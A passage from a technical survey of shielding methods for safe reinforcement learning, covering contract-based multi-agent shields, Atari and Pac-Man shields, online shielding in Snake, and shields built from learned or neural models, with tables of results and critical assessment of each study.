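The paper also gives collision counts for a simulation with continuous positions, again with known dynamics. In a task where agents spread out to reach separate targets, agents trained only with a safety penalty averaged 1.3 collisions with four agents and 38.2 with twelve. Agents using the same learning algorithm with dynamic shields had no collisions in either case.

Some rules are impossible to enforce with separate shields unless the agents can rely on each other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the combination (1,1) is unsafe. If each shield must account for every choice the other agent might make, both must block 1. This leaves only (0,0) and rules out (1,0), which may be the most rewarding choice.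 If the second agent commits to choosing 0, the first agent's shield can safely allow 1.

Adalat and colleagues call such a set of commitments a contract. Before training, their software searches for contracts and certifies those that the agents can always keep and that imply the team's safety specification. Each contract gives every agent its own list of allowed actions, so the agents don't need to communicate during a run. During training, a selection algorithm tries the certified contracts for blocks of episodes and favours those with the highest team reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, which preserves the guarantee.

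A task with pressure plates shows how the commitments help. Two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to the goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without commitments, a separate shield has to assume that the other agents may step off their plates at any time, so it kept the runner out of the doorways, which made the goal unreachable. Under the contract, the other two agents commit to staying on their plates, so the runner can pass through the doors.

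Three of the six test environments are simplified warehouse, railway and foraging tasks, each with two agents. In the warehouse, an empty robot must not keep blocking one carrying a requested shelf. On the railway, the trains share a single track and must not deadlock. In the foraging task, the agents must lift a food item together, and a failed attempt counts as a violation. The table gives average training times over three runs of a million steps for agents that learn independently with proximal policy optimization.

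| Task | Contracts certified, of those checked | Hours, no shield | Hours, ordinary separate shields | Hours, contract shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 16 of 1,369 | 0.90 | none exists | 0.96 |
| Railway | 337 of 4,097 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Foraging | 390 of 4,097 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Contract shields added at most about 10% to training time, not counting the search for contracts. Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contract shields earned more reward, and their results approached those of a shielded central controller that chooses every agent's action. In the warehouse, ordinary separate shields cannot enforce the rule, because whether one robot gets out of the way depends on what both robots do in the same step.

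Adalat and colleagues plot violations and interventions but tabulate only training times and numbers of contracts. They also point out that a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn, which is another reason permissiveness predicts reward poorly.

The reward results call for some caution because three runs are fewer than the minimum of five that Hamilton and colleagues cite. Adalat and colleagues also turned off the selection algorithm's exploration bonus for the foraging task, because some certified contracts there were safe but had poor rewards. Someone applying the method to a new task would not know in advance whether to do the same.

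### Why the shielded agents learned faster

Most of these tasks give a reward only at the goal, so an agent learns little until it has reached the goal a few times. Suppose a path runs beside lava for 20 steps, and at each step one of the four moves lands in the lava and ends the episode. An agent that moves at random survives all 20 steps with probability $0.75^{20}\approx0.003$, or about once in 315 attempts. A pre-shield removes the move into the lava, so every attempt lasts long enough to give the agent a chance of finding the goal. Könighofer and colleagues expect the largest gains where rewards are sparse, for the same reason.

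A shield also reduces what the agent has to learn. In a gridworld with an adversary, an unshielded agent has to learn evasion and navigation at the same time, and every capture affects its estimates of both. A shielded agent needs to learn only navigation. This advantage disappears if the danger is easy to learn or far from any useful route, because the shield then blocks actions the agent would soon have given up anyway.

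Both effects depend on information that only the shielded agent has. The designer calculates the shield from the exact rules of the environment, while the unshielded agent has to discover those rules by trial and error. On boards this small, a computer could often use the rules to calculate the best safe policy directly, without any learning. The gain in sample efficiency therefore measures how useful it is to know the dangers in advance, but doesn't account for the work of obtaining that knowledge. This takes almost no effort when software generates the model from the game's code, but can take considerable effort and expertise elsewhere. Ablation studies address whether the unshielded baselines were fair in other respects.

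### When the safety model is the environment

An exact model also makes a shield look less restrictive than it may be in practice, because a shield for a warehouse or a street usually needs a coarser model that overstates the danger. The patrolling adversary is a mild example of this mismatch. None of the gridworld experiments with known dynamics gave the shield a model that left out a danger, so they do not measure how quickly violations return when the model is too optimistic.

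These experiments also do little to test whether the shield checks the right state. In most applications, the designer has to write a function that turns the agent's observations into states of the safety model, and a mistake in that function makes the shield check the wrong state. MiniGridSafe needs no such function because the environment and the model share the same states. The experiments also don't show how shielding scales, since Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state of the model individually, which they acknowledge restricts it to small state spaces.

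In their last experiment, Xiao and colleagues replaced the known dynamics of the continuous simulation with a neural network trained on 300,000 samples, and also removed the agents' ability to brake. The reported safety rate stayed above 90%, but the agents were no longer free of collisions. Because both changes were made at once, their effects cannot be separated.

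## Arcade games, where the rules or the emulator serve as the safety model

Arcade games, unlike gridworlds, have too many states for software to list. An Atari agent usually learns from the screen alone, without access to the rules in the game's code that control the other objects. Experimenters have therefore built shields from a few hand-written rules, a statistical model of the opponents, or the emulator, the program that imitates the console and runs the game.

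### Two rules for a submarine

In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that picks up divers and must avoid or destroy various objects. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues wrote two safety rules for it. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without divers while it still has enough oxygen. To check these rules, the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers on board, which it read directly from the simulator's state. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and it received only images of the screen.

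The shielded submarine broke neither rule, and its score during training was about the same as without the shield. Shielding therefore did not improve sample efficiency, as it had in most of the gridworlds, probably because the two rules cover little of what makes the game hard. The agent still has to learn by trial and error to avoid or destroy everything else in the water. Alshiekh and colleagues do not report how often the unshielded submarine broke the rules, so the experiment does not show how many violations the shield prevented. It does show that a shield can enforce a rule on an agent that learns from pixels, as long as the shield gets the relevant numbers from another source.

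### Pac-Man and a statistical model of the ghosts

A submarine's oxygen is easy to predict, but a ghost in Pac-Man is not. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2018, estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observation. They watched each ghost in small mazes and counted its moves. Instead of recording Pac-Man's exact position, they divided the maze into zones relative to the ghost, such as near or far and north or south. Let $h(e,c)$ be the number of times a ghost at position $v$ took exit $e$ while Pac-Man was in zone $c$. The estimated probability that the ghost takes this exit is

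$$B(e \mid v,c)=\frac{h(e,c)}{\sum_{e'}h(e',c)},$$

where the sum runs over all exits from $v$. Because the zones are relative, the same model works in other mazes. It will be wrong about any ghost whose moves depend on something other than the zone.

The safety model leaves out the dots that Pac-Man eats, because each dot is either present or gone and would double the number of states. Without them, the model of the classic maze has roughly $10^{12}$ states instead of $10^{50}$. That is still too many to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues limited the lookahead to 10 steps and computed the risks for each position separately. They ignored ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man within the lookahead, calculated the risk from each of the others on its own, and then combined the results.

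Their shield uses a relative risk threshold. An action passes if

$$\delta\cdot \text{risk}(s,a)\le \min_{a'}\text{risk}(s,a').$$

With $\delta=0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one available. The shield allows only the safest actions at $\delta=1$ and every action at $\delta=0$. This is the original version of the δ-shield that Heck and colleagues later tested. It always leaves the agent at least one action, but it sets no upper limit on risk. If the safest move has a 40% chance of ending in capture, $\delta=0.5$ also allows a move with an 80% chance. The software lowers $\delta$ temporarily when Pac-Man stops making progress.

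The agent was a simple learner that used only the distance to the nearest dot and two warning signs for ghosts. It gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze and number of ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield | Time to compute the shield |
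|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x7, one | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17x6, two | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17x10, three | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27x25, four | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

An episode ends in either a win or a capture, so the shielded agent's violation rate per episode was 16% with one ghost, 60% with two, 93% with three and about 100% with four. In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score by 469 points by delaying capture but hardly ever prevented it. Nearly every game there ended with the 500-point penalty, with or without the shield. Excluding the penalty, the shielded Pac-Man averaged about 840 points per game and the unshielded one 371, so the shielded Pac-Man ate more than 80 dots in an average game before a ghost caught it.

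Jansen and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to the 10-step lookahead, which is too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled by three or four ghosts. Their shortcut of treating the ghosts separately may also contribute. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, it could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so each separate calculation may give a risk of zero even though the two ghosts together have trapped it. The mazes also get larger as the number of ghosts increases, so the effect of more ghosts cannot be separated from that of a longer game in the table.

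A warehouse simulation in the same paper suggests that shielding only the most crowded area can save computation. The forklifts crowd around the exit. When the shield covered only the eight crossings nearest the exit, the share of successful episodes rose from 16% to 71%, and covering more crossings had very little further effect.

### Computing the shield during play

A shield computed in advance must cover many positions that the agent may never reach. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead computed the shield during play. They tested it on a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first and loses if it collides. A snake can change direction only at crossings. While it travels along a corridor, the software works out where the opponent could be when the snake arrives at the next crossing. For each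 exit, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the number of steps it looks ahead. If the opponent makes a choice in the meantime, the software updates the result.

They timed 200 of these computations on a laptop processor. With a lookahead of up to 17 steps, each took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Computation time grows exponentially with the lookahead, and near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest computations took minutes. The length of the snakes had little effect on computation time, although the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with snake length.

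Könighofer and colleagues compare these times with the roughly six hours it took to compute the largest Pac-Man shield. Online shielding takes less time in a short game, but it repeats its computation at every decision. At one second per decision, 21,600 decisions take as long as the six-hour computation. Online shielding also has no upper limit on its computation time, so the agent needs a safe way to wait if the result is late. It suits a robot that spends minutes on each task much better than an Atari agent that picks a new action every few frames.

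With a lookahead of 15 steps, the shielded snake never lost a training game by colliding. After training, with the shield still on, it won 96 of 100 games, while the unshielded snake won 54.

An extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), tested whether the agent had learned to play safely by itself. It used deep Q-networks and added an "informed" shield, which penalizes the agent 100 points for every action the shield blocks. The shields had an absolute risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.5. One agent earned a reward for any win, including by cutting off the other snake, so it had a reason to take risks. After 270,000 training steps, each version of this agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

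| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. With the shield on after training, the four versions performed about equally well, and the snake lost only when its opponent finished its apples first. With the shield off, every agent that had trained with one did worse than the agent that had trained without one. The penalties reduced this shield dependence but did not eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It applies to an action that could lead to a crash several moves later, so the agent may find it harder to learn what the danger is.

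A more cautious agent, which earned nothing extra for cutting off its opponent, showed the same pattern on another map. A strict threshold combined with penalties clearly reduced its collisions once the shield was off, but the agent trained without a shield still had fewer. The table covers one trained policy per setting, so the ranking among the three shielded versions may be due to chance. The gap of at least 94 wins between the shielded versions and the unshielded agent is too large to be noise from the 1,000 test games, though other training runs might give a different gap.

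### Forty-three properties for Atari games

Pac-Man and Snake each need a model of the opponents' behaviour. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) avoided needing one by using the emulator as the safety model. They worked with the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games for testing learning agents. Before building a shield, they checked how safely existing agents played.

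The study defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Its software detects violations from the number of lives, the score or the pixels on the screen. The pixel checks took the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. Some properties, such as not losing a life, apply to many games, while others are specific to one, such as avoiding cars in Freeway or not getting knocked out in Boxing.

Giacobbe and Kroening call a property shallow if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently at most 10 frames earlier. For example, in Assault, the player loses a life if firing too often overheats the gun, but can prevent this at the last moment by not firing. They call a property minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of the human reference score. One example is hitting at least one pin in Bowling.

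They describe the choice of properties as highly subjective, and some properties measure skill more than safety. For example, one marks every throw in Bowling that is not a strike as unsafe. A low pass rate on the whole suite is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a failure on a shallow property, since an agent could avoid violating a shallow property with little foresight.

The seven agents came from five learning algorithms, some in more than one implementation. Giacobbe and Kroening started from 29 algorithms and picked four of the best performers that had trained agents available: Ape-X, A3C, IQN and Rainbow. They added the older DQN for comparison. Each agent played each game from 30 starting states and satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe.

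That made $7\times43=301$ analyses, and the agent satisfied the property in 72 (24%) of them. Twenty-four of the 43 properties, including the one about the overheating gun, were violated by every agent. Only four were satisfied by all seven agents, and three of those were minimal. This makes sense because an agent that violates a minimal property earns almost no reward, so ordinary training already discourages the violation.

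In most analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. No algorithm reached a safety score of 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which suggests that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time and that violations are relatively rare.

Higher-scoring agents were safer on average, but a high score did not guarantee that an agent would satisfy a given property. The correlation between safety and reward was $r=0.69$, so a linear relationship accounts for about 48% of the variance. Part of this correlation is built in, because several properties are defined by the score or the loss of a life.

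### Searching for a safe path

The bounded-prescience shield is a post-shield that searches the near future in the emulator. At each decision it works as follows, with $H$ as the lookahead:

1. It simulates the agent's own policy for $H$ steps. If this path contains no violation, the agent's action goes ahead.
2. If the path contains a violation, the shield rolls the emulator back and tries other sequences of actions. It blocks any first action that does not begin at least one safe path of $H$ steps.
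3. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one the agent prefers most. The agents' networks rank all the actions, so the shield always has a complete list of preferences.
4. If no action begins a safe path, the shield falls back on the original policy.

With $n$ actions available at each step and a lookahead of $H$ steps, the search may examine up to $n^H$ paths. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so a lookahead of 5 allows $18^5\approx1.9$ million paths, and a lookahead of 10 allows about 3.6 trillion. The search usually examines far fewer because the agent's own path is often safe, and the search can stop there. The shield also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next.

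One safe path is enough because the emulator is deterministic. Repeating the same actions from the same state gives the same result. But the path may end just before a dead end, and the shield detects a dead end only once the violation is within $H$ steps.

The formal guarantee requires only that the agent take an action that begins a safe path if one exists. If none exists, it requires nothing, so an agent can lose a life even though its shield meets the guarantee.

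### What five steps of lookahead repaired

Giacobbe and Kroening added the shield, with $H=5$, to the DQN and IQN agents and reran them from the same 30 starting states. Without further training, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties. According to the paper, a lookahead of 3 steps was enough to repair the properties it classed as simple. The shield also repaired some harder properties that the original agent had already satisfied in most runs.

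DQN had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties (60%), with or without the shield, and IQN had none on 21 (49%). These results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the shield improves the safety of all agents across all games, because they cover only two of the seven agents and include many properties with no improvement.

A short lookahead fails in Bowling because the violation, missing every pin, occurs hundreds of frames after the throw that caused it. At the throw, every five-step path looks safe, so the shield accepts any action. Once the miss is within five steps, no action can prevent it, and the shield falls back on the original policy. Looking far enough ahead to judge the throw is impractical by brute force, since even 100 steps with 18 actions allow more than $10^{125}$ paths.

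A longer lookahead is therefore not a general solution. The bounded-prescience shield works well when the last few actions cause the violation and a different action can still prevent it, as with the overheating gun. For a bowling throw, the designer would need a safety model that predicts the ball's path directly, much as the water tank's model predicts the water level without trying every sequence of valve settings.

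The shielded agents earned only marginally more reward on average. Giacobbe and Kroening think this explains why ordinary training leaves the violations in place, since an agent that learns from reward gains little by removing them. The small gain is also a reason for caution about the correlation of 0.69. Greater skill may make agents both safer and higher-scoring, in which case preventing violations would not raise the score by the same amount. However, the shield mostly repaired easy properties, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward an agent would gain by satisfying the hard ones.

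### The thirty starting states

The starting states differ only in how many "no operation" commands, from 0 to 29, the software sends before the agent takes over. During these commands, the other objects move and the game's random number generator may reach a different state. After that, both the game and the agent are deterministic, so each starting state has exactly one continuation. Running all 30 continuations to the end therefore shows whether each is safe, with no sampling error for these starts.

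It does not extend to other sources of randomness. Many Atari experiments use sticky actions, where the game repeats the previous action with some probability, such as 25%, at each frame. Others repeat each action a random number of times, or begin from positions that a human player reached. Giacobbe and Kroening describe all of these but ran their analyses only with the delayed starts. They also limited episodes to five minutes, so a violation later in a game would not count.

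If someone treated the 30 starts as a random sample from a wider range of conditions, the $3/N$ bound would rule out only violation rates above about 10%. Sticky actions would also make the shield's search less reliable. The shield might find a safe path that begins with a move to the left, but the game might repeat the previous move to the right instead. The shield would have to check every possible combination of repeats or accept some risk, as the probabilistic shields do.

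### An advantage that robots lack

The emulator is an unusually good safety model because it contains the full state of the game, including the 128 bytes of memory that determine what happens next, while the agent sees only the screen. The shield can try an action, observe how the other objects respond, and then restore the earlier state. It can predict even events that look random to a player, because its copy of the game has the same random number generator in the same state.

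A robot cannot undo a collision to try another movement. It has to estimate its current state from its sensors, then predict the result of a movement with a simulator or a set of equations. Small errors in that estimate can grow with each simulated step, so a longer lookahead may make the prediction less reliable as well as require more computation. People and other machines may also respond differently each time. The Atari results therefore show only what a short search can achieve with a perfect model, not how well it would work with an approximate one, such as the learned world models that some Atari shields use.

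### Game agents since 2025

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines an action filter with much faster learning. Its agent was tested on Atari-100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 steps of play, and it also learns from recorded games. A hand-specified function labels each action in each state as permitted or forbidden, and a post-shield replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, measured by squared distance. This measure suits motor commands better than joystick commands, because the distance between joystick commands depends on how the programmer numbers them.

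Their method also addresses the credit-assignment problem in another way. The agent stores only the action the game actually executed, and considers only permitted actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Its value estimates therefore match what will happen with the shield in place. But the agent may keep proposing forbidden actions, so the policy could come to depend on the shield.

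The agent reached a normalized mean score of 3.02, which Cai and colleagues report as 45% above earlier methods that combine recorded and new games. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 5,024 points, compared with 3,869 for RLPD, the method it builds on. In Hero, however, it scored 7,426, while an agent that learned only from recorded games scored 17,645. The full method also changes how the agent samples its training data, so the difference from RLPD does not isolate the shield's effect.

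These scores add to the evidence that agents can play well when their actions are filtered. They are less informative about safety, because the guarantee depends on the function that labels the actions. That function has to label an action as bad when the agent takes it, even if the damage comes hundreds of frames later, as in Bowling. Pranger and Könighofer's gridworld software computes such delayed risks, but it needs an explicit model of the environment.

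The 2021 violation counts are for agents whose algorithms date from 2015 to 2018. Game agents have since become more capable, and the correlation with reward suggests that they may satisfy more of the 43 properties. Higher scores alone would not show this, however, because the bounded-prescience shield removed whole classes of violations while barely changing the score.

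## Experiments with safety models learned from data

Most of the shields described so far started with a safety model, taken from written rules or an emulator. A robot on an unfamiliar floor has no such model, so its shield has to learn one from experience. Early in training, the model can underestimate a danger, so that the shield allows violations, or overestimate one, so that the shield blocks harmless actions and the agent may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

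Researchers have tried three main designs:

- A learned transition model. Software counts what happened after each action, builds a finite model from the record, and calculates which actions are safe much as it would with a hand-written model.
- A neural world model. A network learns to predict what the environment will do next, and the shield simulates possible futures in it before the agent acts.
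- A safety critic. A table or network learns to estimate directly how likely a behaviour is to stay safe, without simulating anything.

### Learning from past accidents

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model. While the agent trains, their software records each sequence of moves by the agent and the environment, together with the outcome. At regular intervals, it builds an automaton from these records and uses the automaton to compute a new worst-case shield.

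Generalizing from the recorded histories is difficult. Suppose an agent opens the valve of a water tank at 99 litres and the tank overflows. In the raw record, each history is a separate branch of a tree, so a shield computed from that tree would stop the agent from opening the valve only after the same sequence of flows, which may never recur. The RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) algorithm shrinks the tree by merging histories that seem to lead to the same state. If it merges two histories that both leave 99 litres in the tank, the shield stops the agent from opening the valve after either one, even if the agent has only tried it after the first.

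The original RPNI merges two histories unless the record contains a counterexample. Early in training there are few counterexamples, so the algorithm often classifies a safe action as unsafe, and the shield blocks exploration the agent needs. Waga and colleagues changed the algorithm to merge histories only when a long stretch of matching behaviour supports it. Their shield also allows any action on which the record has no data.

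A shield based on a learned automaton can prevent repeats of known accidents and some similar ones, but not the first accident of a new kind. The only formal guarantee is that the automaton is consistent with all the data recorded so far. Violations are most likely early in training, when there is little data to generalize from.

Waga and colleagues compared their shield with an unshielded agent and with safe padding, an older method that treats every observation as a separate state and keeps the agent away from areas that might be dangerous. Their shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training and often led to a better final controller. The extra computation time was not prohibitive.

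### Learning the probabilities of a known map

The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with more information. The designer supplies the states, marks the unsafe ones and lists which transitions are possible. Only the probabilities are missing. With the default settings, the method works as follows:

1. The agent trains with Q-learning while the software counts how often each action leads to each next state.
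2. Every 1,000 episodes, the software turns the counts into an interval for each transition probability.
3. A model checker calculates the probability that the agent can stay safe for the next 100 steps after each action, assuming the worst values in all the intervals.
4. The shield allows actions with a risk of at most 5%. If there are none, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

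The assumption in the third step makes the shield "robust". If an action's risk is estimated from the data to be between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action. An "optimistic" shield uses the lower bound and allows it.

A robust shield treats an untested action much like a dangerous one, so the agent may never gather the data that would show the action is safe. The researchers therefore let the agent choose at random among all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found an acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed more promising ones. But these unchecked choices rule out any strict safety guarantee during training. A 20-step episode has a 64% chance of including at least one ($1-0.95^{20}$), though many of them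 are harmless.

The five environments have between 202 and 2,000 states, and the researchers trained 100 agents per setting. They compared the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent and with an "oracle" shield, which uses the same method but knows the true probabilities. In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents with the oracle shield. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, even though it was penalized for violations.

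The largest difference came in the gravity environment, where the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows the final policies.

| Agent in the gravity environment | Average reward | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without access to the probabilities, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the oracle but reduced the agent's reward by a further 58%.

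In the aircraft environment, where the agent must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, the adaptive shield led to a slightly riskier and more rewarding policy than the oracle. About 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the intervals for that route were narrow. Better routes had wide intervals and looked worse, so the robust shield's pessimism about unfamiliar routes kept the agent on a less safe one.

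The shield used in the first 1,000 episodes is built without data. At that point, a robust shield classifies nearly every action as unsafe, so it mostly uses its fallback rule. The first update improves the model the most. In three environments, it also temporarily lowered the agent's reward, because the agent had adapted to the old shield and now faced different restrictions.

More frequent updates had mixed results. Each cell shows the final policy's reward and its probability of an unsafe episode.

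| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion (walk around a predator) | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94; 12.9% | −10.74; 9.7% | 78.71; 5.4% | −2.32; 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89; 8.3% | 5.27; 4.5% | 57.05; 3.6% | 8.27; 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72; 7.0% | 6.06; 4.0% | 57.93; 3.6% | 12.92; 8.2% |

With updates every 250 episodes, the final policies were riskier in three of these environments. In the gravity environment, they were perfectly safe but earned negative reward. This is probably because an early update commits the shield to the first route the agent finds. No single interval worked best everywhere, and a designer would have to choose one before knowing which kind of environment the agent faces.

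Lookahead had a more predictable effect. In the gravity environment, 47.1% of episodes were unsafe with a lookahead of 6 steps, 13.2% with 50 steps, and 1.5% with 200 steps. The average reward fell from 24.61 to 19.36 and then 1.24. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

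### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a record of someone else's behaviour. It never acts during training, so the only violations that matter are those already in the record and those after deployment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such a record. Their method also requires as input which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

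Each interval in their model consists of an estimate plus or minus a margin

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the action appears in the record for that state and $\delta_T$ is the permitted probability that this one interval is wrong. The intervals share an overall error allowance of 10%. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, $\delta_T$ is 0.0001. After 100 tries without an accident, the margin is still about 0.22, so the shield has to allow for an accident probability of up to roughly 22%. Getting the margin down to 0.05 takes about 2,000 tries of the same action in the same state.

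In return, the method guarantees with at least 90% confidence that every action the shield allows leaves the agent a way to meet the risk threshold in the real environment, if the threshold is achievable in every state. The guarantee applies to each decision separately and does not limit the total risk of an episode. The adaptive shield can also use intervals with this kind of guarantee, but in its experiments they sometimes remained too wide to be useful. Its default intervals are narrower but lack the guarantee.

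Galesloot and colleagues added their shield to two algorithms for "safe policy improvement", where "safe" means only that the new policy is unlikely to perform much worse than the one that produced the data. One of the algorithms copies the old policy wherever the data contain too few examples, including any dangerous behavior. The shielded version first removes the actions that the shield blocks.

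The experiments tested both algorithms in four simulated environments: random decision problems with traps, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a small Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. The first three have between 26 and 64 states, and the maze has about 118,000. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The reported results are the average performance and the 1% conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average of the ten worst runs.

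On small datasets, the shielded algorithms consistently did better on both measures, and the gains were generally larger in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. On the frozen lake, shielded policies learned from little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, while the unshielded policies neither avoided the holes nor reached the goal. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded algorithms performed similarly.

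The gain on the smallest datasets probably comes more from the designer's knowledge than from the record. For most of the environments, the copying algorithm starts to treat the data on an action as reliable once the record contains more than three examples of it. With so few examples, the margin in the calculation above is greater than 1, so the interval is useless. The shield can still favor actions that cannot lead into a hole, because it was given the map, which the unshielded algorithms did not have.

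Galesloot and colleagues also infer safety from reward. In their environments only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a negative average proves that a policy sometimes enters them. But a policy that sometimes enters unsafe states can still have a positive average if it usually reaches the goal. The results are therefore stronger evidence of better performance than of a specific violation rate.

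In some environments, the old policy filtered by the shield performed worse with a larger dataset. More data narrowed the intervals, so more actions met the fixed threshold, which had suited a small dataset but was too lenient for a large one.

### Simulating the future in a neural network

The methods above need a list of states, which is impractical when the agent observes a screen or a camera image. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2022) introduced latent shielding, which replaces the list with a neural world model. According to Galesloot and colleagues, the shield simulates future trajectories in the network's compressed internal representation (the "latent space") and estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) developed the idea further.

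In outline, such a shield works in four steps:

1. The network compresses the current observation into a list of numbers.
2. Starting from those numbers, it generates many possible continuations of the agent's behaviour.
3. A predictor labels each simulated state as safe or unsafe.
4. The shield compares the share of unsafe continuations with a threshold and overrides the agent if the share is too high.

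The procedure resembles the emulator-based search of bounded-prescience shielding, but the simulator is now an approximation, which weakens the guarantee through both sampling error and model error. If none of 100 independent continuations is unsafe, the $3/N$ rule limits the sampling error to about 3%. This limit applies only to the world as the network models it, and more sampling does not reduce the model error. For example, if the network has never learned that a certain object is deadly, running more simulations will not reveal the danger.

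The predictor also needs examples of violations. Unless someone supplies them in advance, the agent has to produce them, so the shield is least reliable at the start of training. Prediction errors build up over a long lookahead. If each prediction has an independent 98% chance of being accurate enough, all 30 predictions in a chain are accurate enough only about 55% of the time.

### Short predictions with a margin for error

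In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) usually predict only one or two steps ahead to limit accumulating errors. Their simulated robots face a different combination of gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping in each episode, and cannot observe these directly. A neural model estimates the current dynamics from recent movements and predicts the next state.

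The shield then adds a safety margin based on the model's recent mistakes, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The basic version sorts past prediction errors and picks one near the top as the margin. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, it picks the 99th smallest. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it exceeds this margin at most 2% of the time. For a moving robot, the distribution changes with its situation, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as errors arrive.

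Near an obstacle, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. A candidate passes if the predicted gap to the nearest obstacle exceeds the minimum distance plus twice the margin, since the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. With a minimum distance of 20 cm and a margin of 5 cm, the predicted gap must exceed 30 cm. The shield picks at random among the best candidates that pass. If none pass, it picks the one with the highest score.

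The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate of the predictions and $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run share of steps at which no safe action can be found. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is 6.9%. Nobody knows $\bar\epsilon$ in advance, and if it is 1, the bound allows every step to be unsafe. The theorem also assumes that the margins really do cover the errors 98% of the time. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield only collects errors and does not yet apply a conformal margin.

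Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a term in the training objective that steers the policy away from actions that incur a cost. Their appendix reports results for both parts added to PPO-Lag, a version of proximal policy optimization that adjusts its penalty for violations during training. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps near the end of training, averaged over three seeds. The last column shows the range across settings with 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidate actions.

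| Robot and task | PPO-Lag | With safety term | With safety term and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.60–2.86 |
| Point, press a button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.67–3.12 |
| Point, push an object | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.82–1.27 |
| Point, drive in a circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.03–4.25 |
| Car, reach a goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.43–3.79 |
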